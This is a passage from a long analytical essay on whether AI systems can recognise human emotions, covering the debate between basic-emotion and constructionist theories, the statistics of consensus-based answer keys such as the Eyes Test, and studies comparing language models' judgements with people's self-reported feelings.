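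Psychologists also disagree about which emotion categories a model would need to find. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, note that theories range from two basic dimensions to more than twenty categories, and they attribute part of the disagreement to methods rather than theory. Researchers also had a practical reason to use faces and fixed labels. According to *Labels and Emotions*, the psychology of expression suited machine learning because both relied on images of faces labeled with emotions.

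The argument in the 2026 paper seems sound, but it supports neither theory. If a classifier's success at finding six emotions reflects its designers' choices, so does another algorithm's failure to find them. Barrett is also a leading member of one of the camps whose studies she reviewed. But the remedy she and her co-authors propose is fair to both sides. According to InternetUA, they want researchers to test the same varied data under different theories and to take account of voice, words and context.

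### The evidence for universal expressions

Basic emotion theorists have much more evidence than machine-learning studies. Their modern research began with the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who proposed nine universal emotions, each with an innate programme that triggers characteristic reactions, including facial ones. Irish recounts that Tomkins's students, most notably Paul Ekman, then looked for evidence that people in different cultures recognise the same expressions.

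In their best-known study, published in 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested Fore people in New Guinea who had had little contact with the outside world. They told participants short stories, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked which of two or three photographs showed the person in the story. Most participants chose the faces Americans would have chosen, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Other researchers have found, in more than a hundred studies, that people recognize emotions across cultures at rates above chance.

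This is good evidence that people in very different societies share some ideas about what faces mean. But someone choosing between two or three photographs can succeed by elimination, and the story already describes the emotion. Later researchers asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs into piles without giving them emotion words, and the Himba participants' piles differed from those of American participants. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) reports that the Americans' piles were closer to the categories Western researchers had proposed.

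Constructionists often explain such differences by the emotion words that people learn, but the evidence for this is mixed. In another study that van Heijst and colleagues describe, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand and Germany but not in the United States. Giving them a label for each category didn't help them learn it.

A larger problem is that the photographs in recognition studies usually show posed expressions. Van Heijst and colleagues, who are sympathetic to both theories, acknowledge that evidence from spontaneous expressions is mostly lacking. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026) likewise finds far more research on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them.

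In a classic experiment, Carney Landis provoked real reactions with music, smells and electric shocks, and compared them with expressions that people posed without feeling anything. The spontaneous expressions varied greatly from person to person, while the posed ones looked more like the supposedly typical expressions. If this holds generally, a system trained on posed faces will learn what people think an emotion looks like.

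Even posed expressions may vary more than the standard photographs suggest. Researchers often ask untrained people to pose an emotion in response to a generic scenario. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied professional actors instead and found that their expressions did not keep to the stereotypes (*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs*). Barrett co-authored this study and many others on this side of the debate.

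Surveys of experts don't settle whether faces reveal emotions. Irish cites one in which 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect" of emotion. A researcher could agree with that because of evidence about the voice, or about what causes fear, and still doubt that a scowl reveals anger.

### Six million videos

The best answer to the complaint about posed faces comes from a 2021 study of ordinary videos, published in *Nature* by Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. A machine-learning system classified facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, during events such as weddings and sports (summarised in Lindquist and colleagues, 2022). Cowen and colleagues looked for 16 types of expression and reported that the associations between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

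This is strong evidence on generality, where the 2019 reviewers had found the research lacking. The artificial conditions of a laboratory can't easily explain the result, and the sample is far larger than psychologists could film themselves. The result also makes it hard to argue that the link between faces and situations is entirely a local convention, although people who post videos on YouTube share a global culture to some extent.

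But Cowen and colleagues measured the link between facial expressions and situations, and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. A smiling wedding guest may be delighted for the couple, or bored but polite. The system had also learned its 16 categories from people's judgements of faces, so it would have reproduced any mistakes those people shared.

The 70% figure measures how similar the associations between expressions and situations were across regions, not how often a given expression occurred in a given situation. With 6 million videos, even a weak association can show up consistently around the world. The study is therefore evidence of common patterns, but it does not show that software can use them to judge what one person feels.

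### Two readings of the same numbers

Some studies compare people's faces with what they report feeling. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined their results in three meta-analyses covering the six classic emotions. For full expressions, the average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean that emotion and expression always went together. Counting partial expressions as well raised it to 0.23. The average correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was 0.30.

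They concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted expressions. The association between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had understated the association by leaving some studies out of their main analyses, such as studies of amusement, which could have counted as happiness.

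They also objected to Durán and Fernández-Dols leaving out studies that follow the same person through different emotions. Some people's faces move much more than others', so comparing one person's expressions across emotions should show the link between feeling and expression more clearly. For the same reason, a system with months of data on someone's face might predict her emotions better than a system with no earlier data on her.

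The two groups use "reliably" to mean different things. Witkower and colleagues are right that the association is real. An effect of this size would be respectable support for a psychological theory, but it is too weak for judging individuals. If the strengths of expressions and feelings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that a person with a stronger-than-average expression also has a stronger-than-average feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

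These studies may underestimate the link. Lee and colleagues note that real emotions are hard to produce reliably in a laboratory, and mild amusement at a film clip may not move the face much. Stronger emotions might be easier to see. But people in a laboratory usually have little reason to hide what they feel, whereas an employee in front of her manager often has a reason to.

### Can both theories be right?

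van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by arguing that they explain different things. In their view, basic emotion theory is about emotion, meaning an evolved state of the body that prepares an animal to act. Constructionism is about feeling, meaning a person's conscious experience of that state. They also argue that both theories give much the same account of what emotions are for, which is to produce the best response to a particular situation.

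This division would help explain why each side finds evidence for its view. It would also make it harder to say what an AI system predicts, because a face might reflect a bodily state that the person experiences and reports as something else.

Leading constructionists rejected the offer. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. They called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" because the theories start from incompatible assumptions and require different methods of evaluation. This is a problem for the 2026 paper's proposal to test the same data under different theories. If supporters of the two theories can't agree on what would count as a fair test, more data may not bring them closer.

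The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* proposes a similar compromise. It attributes innate behaviours to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learned emotion concepts mainly to the cortex. The post also correctly notes that the correlation between situations and facial expressions is more than zero and less than perfect, which rules out the extreme version of each position. For assessing AI, this point is probably more useful than deciding between the theories, because a system's accuracy depends on how strong the correlation is, whatever causes it.

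### Which AI claims the critique reaches

The critique applies most directly to software that infers an emotion from a face alone. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several such tools assumed that faces match feelings while researchers were still debating the question. High accuracy on posed photographs doesn't answer the objection that most angry people don't look like the people in those photographs.

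The case that faces do not reveal emotions does not apply to software that only detects facial movements. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors to open when someone smiled. The doors work whether or not the employee is happy. Barrett and colleagues do not object to the Facial Action Coding System, a standard method psychologists use to describe facial movements without interpreting them. They recommend calling a smile a smile unless there is good evidence that it expresses happiness. An AI system could be far better than people at detecting a slight lip movement, but that would not show that the movement expresses contempt.

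GPT-4o's results on the eyes tests fall somewhere between these cases. The critique gives no reason to doubt that the model chose the answer scored as correct more often than most people did, but it is a strong reason not to describe this as reading what the people in the photographs felt.

The critique does not undermine the other main results, because they came almost entirely from written exam questions, short stories and transcripts. These tasks supply the context that constructionists say is missing from a photograph. In the scowl example, the starting probability of anger mattered more than the scowl in identifying anger, and a description of the situation changes that probability.

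Constructionists would still object to treating one emotion as the correct answer to a situation. One person who loses a job may feel fear while another feels relief, so situations, like faces, need a reliable and specific link to emotions before anyone can infer emotions from them. Gandhi and colleagues' participants often disagreed about what a character would feel. The argument about faces doesn't settle how serious this problem is for language models, because it concerns a different kind of evidence.

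Newer systems can combine a face with a voice, a transcript and knowledge of the situation. A developer could measure how much the face contributes by hiding it and seeing how far accuracy falls. It might not fall much, given how well the observers in Hodges and Kezer's review did from sound alone. If a system is nearly as accurate without the face, its developer may have good grounds for saying that it infers emotions, but not that it reads them from faces.

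## The case that the tests reward agreement with the majority

Measuring how far a system's accuracy falls when the face is hidden is informative only if the accuracy score is meaningful. On many tests that use faces or voices, a prediction counts as accurate when it matches what a group of observers said. Critics argue that a system can score higher than every one of those observers on such a test without noticing anything they missed. The argument relies only on simple statistics and holds whether or not faces reveal emotions.

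### Shared signal and individual noise

Suppose 20 people watch clips of strangers talking about their day and rate how frustrated each stranger is. Each rating combines a shared signal with the rater's individual noise. The shared signal is whatever the clip conveys to people in general, such as a tight voice or a story about a cancelled train. Noise arises when, for example, one rater gives everybody high numbers or another looks at his phone during a clip.

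Each clip's label is the average of its 20 ratings. Noise pushes some ratings up and others down, so most of it cancels out in the average, leaving the signal the ratings share.

How much of it cancels depends on the single-rater reliability, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). This is the proportion of the variation in one person's ratings that comes from the shared signal. It is also the correlation to expect between two people who rate the same clips. The reliability of a label that averages n raters is then:

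R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.4 and there are 20 raters, R is 8 / 8.6, or 0.93. This means signal makes up 40% of the variation in one person's ratings and 93% of the variation in the label.

A system that outputs only the shared signal for each clip would correlate with the label at the square root of R, or about 0.96. It would fall short of 1 only because a little noise remains in the label. A person from outside the panel who is as good as its members would correlate with the label at about 0.61, because her ratings contain noise of their own, which multiplies the correlation by the square root of ρ, or 0.63.

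Everything in the system's output was already present in the ratings of the people it outscored, 0.96 to 0.61, even though that lead looks superhuman. A model can learn what the ratings have in common quite easily, because the best way to predict many noisy ratings of the same thing is to predict their average. A language model has also read what a great many people have written about feelings, which may have a similar effect.

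The system's lead is larger when people agree less. These figures assume 20 raters throughout:

| Single-rater reliability (ρ) | System's correlation with the label | Outside rater's correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Choosing subtle, ambiguous clips to make a test harder may therefore make it easier for a machine to outscore people by a wide margin.

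None of these correlations involves what the people in the clips felt. Suppose the shared signal correlates with their feelings at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. The system's predictions would then also correlate with those feelings at 0.50. The average of 20 raters would reach about 0.48, because it still contains a little noise, and a single rater would reach about 0.32.

The gain over an individual is real, and anyone who had to choose between the system and one stranger should choose the system. But the gain comes from removing noise, so better training can't take the system past 0.50 if it only learns to reproduce the shared signal more exactly.

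Scoring people against a consensus label can even penalise those who read emotions correctly. If someone always knew exactly what the people in the clips felt, her answers would correlate with the shared signal at 0.5 and with the label at about 0.48. She would score worse than the ordinary outside rater, who gets 0.61 by making many of the same mistakes as the panel.

The model is a simplification, and its most questionable part is how it treats noise. It counts every departure from the shared signal as error, but some raters depart from it because they know something the others don't. A rater whose sister smiles when furious may spot the same thing in a stranger, but the other raters' answers will outweigh hers in the average.

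Disagreement is also concentrated on certain items, whereas carelessness alone would spread it evenly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and between students and models. These texts were political, not emotional, but an ambiguous sigh probably divides raters in the same way. Such an item may have no correct answer, in which case a system that scores well on it has only guessed what most raters chose.

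### The same effect in multiple choice

The effect is easier to see in most of the tests in this debate because they offer a list of words instead of a scale. If 60% of people pick the most common answer to each question and the test-maker scores it as correct, the average person gets 60% and a system that always picks that answer gets 100%.

If everyone has a 60% chance of getting each question right, about one person in 100 million would get a perfect score on a 36-question test. A system could therefore outscore everyone who has ever taken the test, even if a majority agreed with its answer to each question. With four options, an answer can be the most common with just 26% of the votes.

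*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures for the benefit of voting. The study used 6,902 recordings in which Italian speakers acted one of six emotions or spoke neutrally, and five listeners judged each recording. Individual judgements matched the acted emotion 66% of the time, while the listeners' most popular answer matched it 79% of the time. Combining the same judgements by vote therefore added almost 13 percentage points.

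In this case the voters had not set the answer key, so the improvement is more than an artefact of scoring. But it is limited, because on the other 21% of recordings the most popular answer differed from the emotion the speaker was acting, most often because listeners confused fear and sadness. A system that had learned the listeners' answers perfectly would score 100% against those answers but 79% against the emotions the speakers were told to act.

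A system can get past that limit by learning from something other than observers. When Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on the acted emotion itself, the best one averaged 82.5% across the seven categories on speakers who were not in its training data. That is slightly higher than the listeners scored by voting, although the two figures come from different sets of recordings. The result shows that a machine can pick up cues that listeners miss if its training rewards doing so, but it doesn't show that the classifier detected feelings, since the speakers were acting.

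The study also shows that a majority label can be arbitrary. On 145 of the 1,380 test recordings, listeners' top answers were tied. A classifier has to be marked against one answer, so the researchers' software took whichever tied emotion came earlier in its list. The best classifier trained on listeners' votes matched the "correct" answer on 92% of the recordings where all five listeners agreed and on 48% of the ties. Its mismatches on the ties are weak evidence of poor performance, because the order of the list determined which answer counted as correct.

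### How the Eyes Test got its answers

The Eyes Test works like the multiple-choice example because its developers selected the items by majority agreement. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) kept rewriting the options for their 40 photographs until most of a panel of eight judges chose the intended word for each.

They then gave the test to 225 adults, of whom 103 were Cambridge students. They kept a photograph if at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any single other word, thresholds they described as arbitrary. Four photographs failed, including one for which 32% chose the intended word and 40% chose a word that was supposed to be wrong. The researchers dropped that photograph without having to decide which word was right.

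The intended word was therefore the most popular answer for all 36 remaining photographs. If the 225 people had voted as a group, they would have scored 36 out of 36, but individually they averaged about 27. How the developers chose the items also helps explain why the human crowds Akben and colleagues assembled came so close to a perfect score.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues explained that they relied on consensus because there is "no objective method" for working out a mental state from an expression. A consensus key also suited their aim, which was to detect subtle social difficulties in autistic adults, 15 of whom averaged 22 out of 36. A test of whether someone reads eyes the way most people do needs the majority's answers. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as accuracy about what the people in the photographs felt, because the pictures came from magazines and nobody recorded those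 feelings.

The consensus may also depend on giving people only four words to choose from. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an opinion piece by researchers who had reviewed the test, describes a 2019 study in which people wrote their own word for each photograph. Fewer than 10% of their words were close in meaning to the official answer, and only 40% agreed with it on whether the mental state was positive, negative or neutral. When people choose from the four words, they pick the official answer about 70% of the time.

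People who saw one of the test's photographs without any words rated the expression as positive on average. The test offers "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified" for it. Many people choose "distrustful", the official answer, probably by eliminating the words that fit worst. A language model may be very good at this kind of elimination without being able to say what the eyes express if given no options.

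The majority answer can also change from one group of people to another. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, checked whether later English-language samples met the original thresholds. In all six samples where they could see which wrong answers people had chosen, between two and four photographs failed the rule about wrong answers. They also cite a Chinese study in which over 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word for a photograph and under 30% chose the official one. The researchers in China changed the key to match the majority, although what the person in the photograph had felt was presumably still the same.

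Higgins and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the test measures a single ability. If it does, people who get one photograph right should be more likely to get the others right. They analysed nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people and found this tendency was weak. In seven samples, the average correlation between items was below 0.15, which counts as low. A single ability did not explain the scores well in any sample, and neither did the usual division into positive, negative and neutral items.

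An earlier review by Higgins and other colleagues found that 63% of 1,461 studies using the test reported no evidence of validity in any of six standard categories, and that the evidence in the rest was often poor. Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, objected that the reviewers had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and had given too much weight to the test's internal structure and too little to how scores relate to other measures. The reviewers stood by their conclusion in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test ...* (2024).

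Murphy and Hall have a point about reporting, since a study that doesn't examine a test's validity isn't evidence that the test is invalid. But the outcome of that dispute matters less for AI than for psychology, because even if the test measured some human ability very well, its answer key would still consist of the answers most people chose.

Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, developed a shorter version of the test and found that scores on it were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately related to perceiving emotions. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had tried to prevent vocabulary from affecting scores by giving people a glossary. If vocabulary still matters, part of GPT-4o's lead could come from knowing exactly how "pensive" differs from "preoccupied", and language models have a lot of that kind of knowledge.

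### Faces with nobody behind them

The Eyes Test uses photographs of real people, who felt something when they were photographed, but *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses faces made by image generators, with prompts such as a request for a 70-year-old woman who seems to experience triumph. Generating the faces had good reasons behind it, since it put nobody's privacy at risk and let the team balance the faces by age, gender and ethnicity. But no one felt the emotions shown, so the answer key can only record how the faces look to other people.

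The observers were 13 people with psychology degrees. For the main test of 2,500 images, four of them rated every image on 40 emotions, from 0 to 7. They agreed very little, even though the team had already removed images with ambiguous expressions. The average Krippendorff's alpha across the emotions was 0.19, not far above the chance level of 0. Alpha was 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger, but slightly below zero for interest, concentration and contemplation.

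These alpha values can serve as rough estimates of ρ in the formula. With a ρ of 0.19 and four raters, the label's reliability is about 0.48. A system that output the shared signal would correlate with the label at 0.70, while a fifth expert would correlate with it at 0.30. For elation, those correlations would be 0.92 and 0.70. Interest has no measurable shared signal, so a high score on it would mean nothing.

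Schuhmann and colleagues report that their own models achieve "human expert performance", meaning that the models agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. That is a low standard, because the experts barely agreed, at 0.20 on a similar scale. The shared-signal model suggests that a system that had fully learned what these experts had in common should agree with each of them at between 0.33 and 0.45, depending on how widely it spread its scores. The EmoNet-Face models are therefore probably still some way from learning everything the experts had in common.

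The researchers warn that a model may imitate people's judgements by using statistical patterns, without understanding the states behind the expressions. They don't claim that their models understand emotions. They think researchers should predict the range of plausible labels for a face instead of looking for a single correct one.

### When two reasonable keys conflict

A defender of the tests could answer that even if any one answer key has problems, sensible keys will mostly agree, so a system that scores well by one of them must know something about emotions. The scenario study by Gandhi and colleagues helps check this because it had two keys for the same stories.

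In the stories about danger, a character was "relieved", according to the theory's key, by a safe outcome she expected and "surprised" by one she didn't. A bad outcome left her "resigned" if she expected it and "devastated" if she didn't.

These labels matched participants' answers only 41% of the time, while agreement among participants was 69%. Such mismatches could arise when, for example, someone expects danger and escapes it. Under the theory she is surprised, which is surely true, but many readers would call her relieved.

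Gandhi and colleagues describe the 41% as a comparison with the majority's choice on each question. By that description, a system that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% when graded against the majority and 41% when graded against the theory. The 69% shows that the participants weren't answering at random, so their disagreement with the theory about the characters isn't just noise.

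The researchers chose the majority's answers because they thought theories may miss how ordinary people judge emotions. That is reasonable for a study of whether models' judgments match human intuitions, which is their stated aim. But their results can't distinguish a model that predicts how people feel from one that predicts how people think others feel.

This criticism applies less to the five emotional intelligence exams, because ordinary people didn't set their answer keys, but a model could still have gained much of its lead by giving popular answers. Researchers could check this by counting how often the most popular human answer matches the official one, and comparing the models with that score instead of the human average. If the models still scored higher, removing noise could not fully explain their lead.

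### Knowing what most people would infer

One reply is that predicting the majority's judgement is itself a social skill that people use constantly. A job applicant rehearsing an answer wants to know whether she sounds confident, even if she is terrified. A film editor needs to know whether the audience will see grief or boredom in a shot. For such questions, the correct answer is what observers would say, so a system that predicts this better than any one friend could is worth consulting.

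Giordano and colleagues make a similar point about audio software, where the right label depends on the use. An archive may want to label recordings by the emotion the speaker was performing, while a search tool may need labels for the emotion listeners will hear.

The majority's judgement is also evidence about the target, often good evidence. In the Italian recordings, all five listeners agreed on 1,792 clips, and every time they named the emotion that the speaker had been asked to act. When the winning answer had only two votes out of five, without a tie, it was right less than half the time. Agreement is weaker evidence when speakers are hiding what they feel rather than trying to be understood, because a good disguise also makes observers agree.

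This reply seems right, but it supports only the claim that a system predicts how most people will judge an expression or a story, not the claim that the system knows what the person feels. Researchers could easily make the first claim, and in many cases the evidence would support it.

If the skill is anticipating other people's reactions, the usual tests also measure it rather crudely. Someone who wants to tell a joke at a funeral needs to know not only whether most of the mourners would laugh, but also how many would not, and whether they would be mildly puzzled or deeply hurt. An answer key that records only the most common answer leaves out the information about these other mourners.

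Researchers can preserve disagreement among people by scoring a system against the full spread of their answers. Giordano and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on all five votes instead of only the most popular answer. These classifiers were no better at naming the most popular emotion, but their probabilities were much closer to how the listeners' votes were split, especially on ambiguous recordings. Gandhi and colleagues asked each language model the same question 20 times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of people's. The models did better than chance on every type of question, though they were less consistent at judging how a character had appraised the situation than at predicting what had happened to her.

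## Can AI predict what people say they feel?

If language models have only learned what most observers would say about someone, their advantage should shrink when the correct answer is what that person reports feeling. Tests scored against self-reports can therefore separate the rival positions better than exams or photographs of eyes. Researchers have run few such tests, and several compared the model with a random guess or an average instead of a human observer.

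### Models against strangers

The most direct comparison is the empathic-accuracy study by Oded and colleagues. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts of people's stories and judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as students did. Some of the students read the same transcripts, while others watched the storytellers on video and so had their faces and voices as well. The result held for positive and negative emotions separately.

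*Not As Good as You Think?* describes a common version of this task, in which the target watches a video of herself and rates from moment to moment how positive or negative she felt. Observers watch the same video and rate how they think she felt, and their score is the correlation between their ratings and hers. An observer whose ratings were always two points too positive would still get a perfect score. A high correlation shows that the observer noticed when her mood changed, but not that he knew how bad she felt or whether she was angry or afraid.

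The contest result is good evidence that the models' success doesn't depend on a consensus key. But a model would have some lead over individual observers here too, because it averages out noise. A stricter test would compare the model with the combined judgments of several observers.

Li and colleagues did combine the judgements of several observers. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who ticked every emotion they thought each of their own posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Three strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

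The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the guessed labels that the author also chose) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the guesser found). For example, one author introduced a pet ringneck dove and ticked love, excitement and optimism. A reader who guessed love and joy would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40.

That is also the models' average score. The similar strangers scored 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28, so the models did clearly better than both groups, though none of the three did well. On at least half of the posts, the dissimilar strangers' vote matched none of the labels the author had chosen.

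The models' lead over the similar strangers came entirely from recall, which was 0.50 against 0.29, while precision was 0.38 for both. The voting rule probably exaggerates this gap, because a word counted only if two of three readers picked it from a list of 28, and readers who agree that an author is pleased may still split between "joy" and "excitement". Individual readers in the similar group had an average recall of 0.39, though the researchers calculated that average differently. The models would probably still be ahead under a more lenient rule. Similar strangers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

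People in this study also labelled the emotions their own posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone who felt miserable but wrote a cheerful post could correctly tick "joy".

### Whose view has the model learned?

Comparing a model with both writers and readers can show whose judgement it resembles. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 1,200 descriptions of real events, written by the people who had experienced them. The writers had already rated each event on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden or pleasant it was, and chosen an emotion for it. Five readers had answered the same questions about each description. Tak and Gratch then put these questions to GPT-4.

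The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Averaging their figures over the 21 appraisals gives these results:

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the readers' average | 0.63 |
| The readers' average and the author | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 and the author | 0.46 |
| Individual readers with one another | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' average than to the author's own ratings on 20 of the 21 appraisals. GPT-4 predicted the author's ratings better than the readers' average did on only six appraisals, mostly by tiny margins. Its emotion labels were also closer to the readers' majority choice than to the authors' own labels, and it predicted the authors' labels about as well as the readers did.

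This is close to what the critics would expect. GPT-4 did nearly as well as five readers combined, which is impressive for one system, but it also seems to have made many of the same mistakes as they did. If their mistakes had been independent, GPT-4 and the readers would have agreed with each other less than they agreed with the author.

GPT-4 and the readers' average were usually accurate about how pleasant an event had been, with agreement of 0.80 and 0.81 respectively. But both scored only 0.12 on whether the author could accept the consequences. That answer probably depends on facts about the author's life that the description didn't include.

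Tak and Gratch think the observer's viewpoint suits a storytelling system, which should follow general social perceptions, but that a system for personal therapy has to match what the individual feels.

### The writer's word against the model's

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used self-reports that people had already posted on Reddit. They collected nearly 34,000 passages in which writers named their own feelings in phrases like "I feel" or "I am", hid the emotion words, and had 14 language models fill in the blanks. The hidden words covered 251 emotions. Because "angry" and "furious" are nearly the same answer, the researchers also converted each hidden word and each model's answer into a profile of eight basic emotions and two sentiments, and checked whether the profiles matched.

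GPT-4o guessed the exact word 31% of the time and the right profile 39% of the time. When it was first shown four similar posts with the answers, it got 36% and 44% right. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct profiles, it scored 0.71 without examples, compared with 0.32 for random profiles.

It's hard to say how good this result is. No human readers filled in the same blanks, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o did better or worse than people. The study also didn't report how well a program would do by always guessing the most common emotion word, which would have been a harder baseline to beat than a random profile.

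The task may also depend as much on phrasing as on feelings. RoBERTa was trained largely to fill in missing words. Though tiny by current standards, it found the exact word 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did without examples. The rest of a passage can also reveal the answer. One writer was "afraid" after getting a film role, and a later sentence, which the models could see, says the writer is "scared" because the director doesn't know about their lack of acting experience.

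Telling the models to reason step by step lowered their average scores, although it had helped the models in Gandhi and colleagues' scenarios. Giving GPT-4o the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer on average, didn't change its accuracy. Even the full post may not contain the facts needed to identify the writer's exact word.

Shu and colleagues then asked three emotion experts to judge 213 passages where GPT-4o's answer and the writer's had different profiles. The experts read each passage with both answers, without knowing which was which, and could choose either, both or neither. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's answer on 97 passages and the writer's on 89, and found both equally good on five. On the other 22, all three experts disagreed.

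The difference between 97 and 89 could easily be due to chance. If the experts had tossed a coin for each of the 186 passages, the split would be at least that uneven about 60% of the time. The experts were unanimous on only 36% of the passages, and one preferred the writers' words overall.

The experts judged which word fitted the text, and writers have no special authority on that. Even a tie therefore wouldn't show that GPT-4o understood the writers as well as they understood themselves. Suppose someone reports feeling guilty because she hasn't visited her sister, who is ill, but her text only complains about her workload. GPT-4o will choose "overwhelmed", and any expert will prefer that answer, because the text leaves out the reason for her guilt.

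The experts' reasons fit this explanation fairly well. When they chose the writer's word, their most common reason was that it matched other details in the passage. When they chose GPT-4o's, they were more likely to say that it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of the emotion.

The trial shows a problem with tests scored against experts' answers. If these experts had set the answer key, GPT-4o would have been marked right on 97 passages and the person who had the feeling would have been marked wrong. The trial also suggests that GPT-4o's low score is partly unfair, because experts often couldn't pick the writer's word from just two options.

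Some writers probably chose their words carelessly, as people do on Reddit. The trial doesn't reveal which ones, but the researchers could have shown writers GPT-4o's word and asked whether they would accept it. If most had accepted it, GPT-4o's real accuracy would be much higher than 44%.

### The average viewer and one viewer

*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) reports a University of Turku study in which 519 people watched short video clips, mostly from Hollywood films. They rated the strength of their feelings on 34 emotions and 14 broader dimensions, such as pleasantness. Each person rated only nine or ten of these 48 for a subset of the clips, so each clip's score on any one of them is an average over ten people.

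GPT-4.1 answered the same question ten times for each clip, using eight still frames and a transcript of any speech. The human ratings of the clips were new, so the model can't have memorised them. Its average ratings correlated with the viewers' at 0.71 for one set of 234 clips and 0.77 for another of 120. The correlation was 0.80 for 300 images that 124 people had rated on eight scales in an earlier study. Suominen also tried a later model, Grok 4.1, which did worse on both sets of clips and equally well on the images.

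These are strong results for predicting the average viewer, but an individual viewer may feel something quite different. A marriage proposal on screen may move most people a little but upset someone whose engagement ended last week. GPT-4 had no information about the individual viewers, so it could not account for such differences.

Suominen calculated how closely individual viewers agreed with the others, so we can estimate how well GPT-4 would predict a single viewer's ratings. The first three rows below are the study's figures for a typical emotion, and the last two are estimates from the shared-signal formula for combining raters.

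| Correlation between | 234 clips | 120 clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the average of ten viewers | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| The averages of two groups of five viewers | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| One viewer and the average of the others | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 and one viewer (estimate) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| One viewer and another viewer (estimate) | 0.25 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 would predict a viewer's feelings better than another viewer's ratings would, but slightly worse than the average of nine other viewers' ratings. It compared similarly with Tak and Gratch's readers. A correlation of 0.37 means that GPT-4 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in one person's ratings.

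According to the thesis, GPT-4 predicts the average response more accurately than single human observers do. GPT-4's predictions were closer to the average than individual viewers' responses were, but the viewers were reporting their own feelings, not predicting other people's. Someone who hates horror films may know that others enjoy them. For a fair comparison, people would have had to guess how the average viewer felt.

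The study also used brain scans of 97 people who had watched many of the same clips. Maps of emotion-related brain activity based on GPT-4's ratings closely resembled maps based on human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.91. Using GPT-4's ratings could therefore save neuroscientists a lot of money on human raters. But the resemblance adds little independent evidence about feelings, because both maps come from the same scans, and two similar sets of ratings should produce similar maps.

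Other studies also find that AI predicts average ratings well. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) report correlations of about 0.9 between GPT-4o and average human ratings of words and images on many scales. They ran each model 20 times to simulate 20 participants, and the runs differed from one another much less than people did. *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* reports correlations for GPT-4 of 0.87 for how pleasant an image was and 0.72 for how arousing it was.

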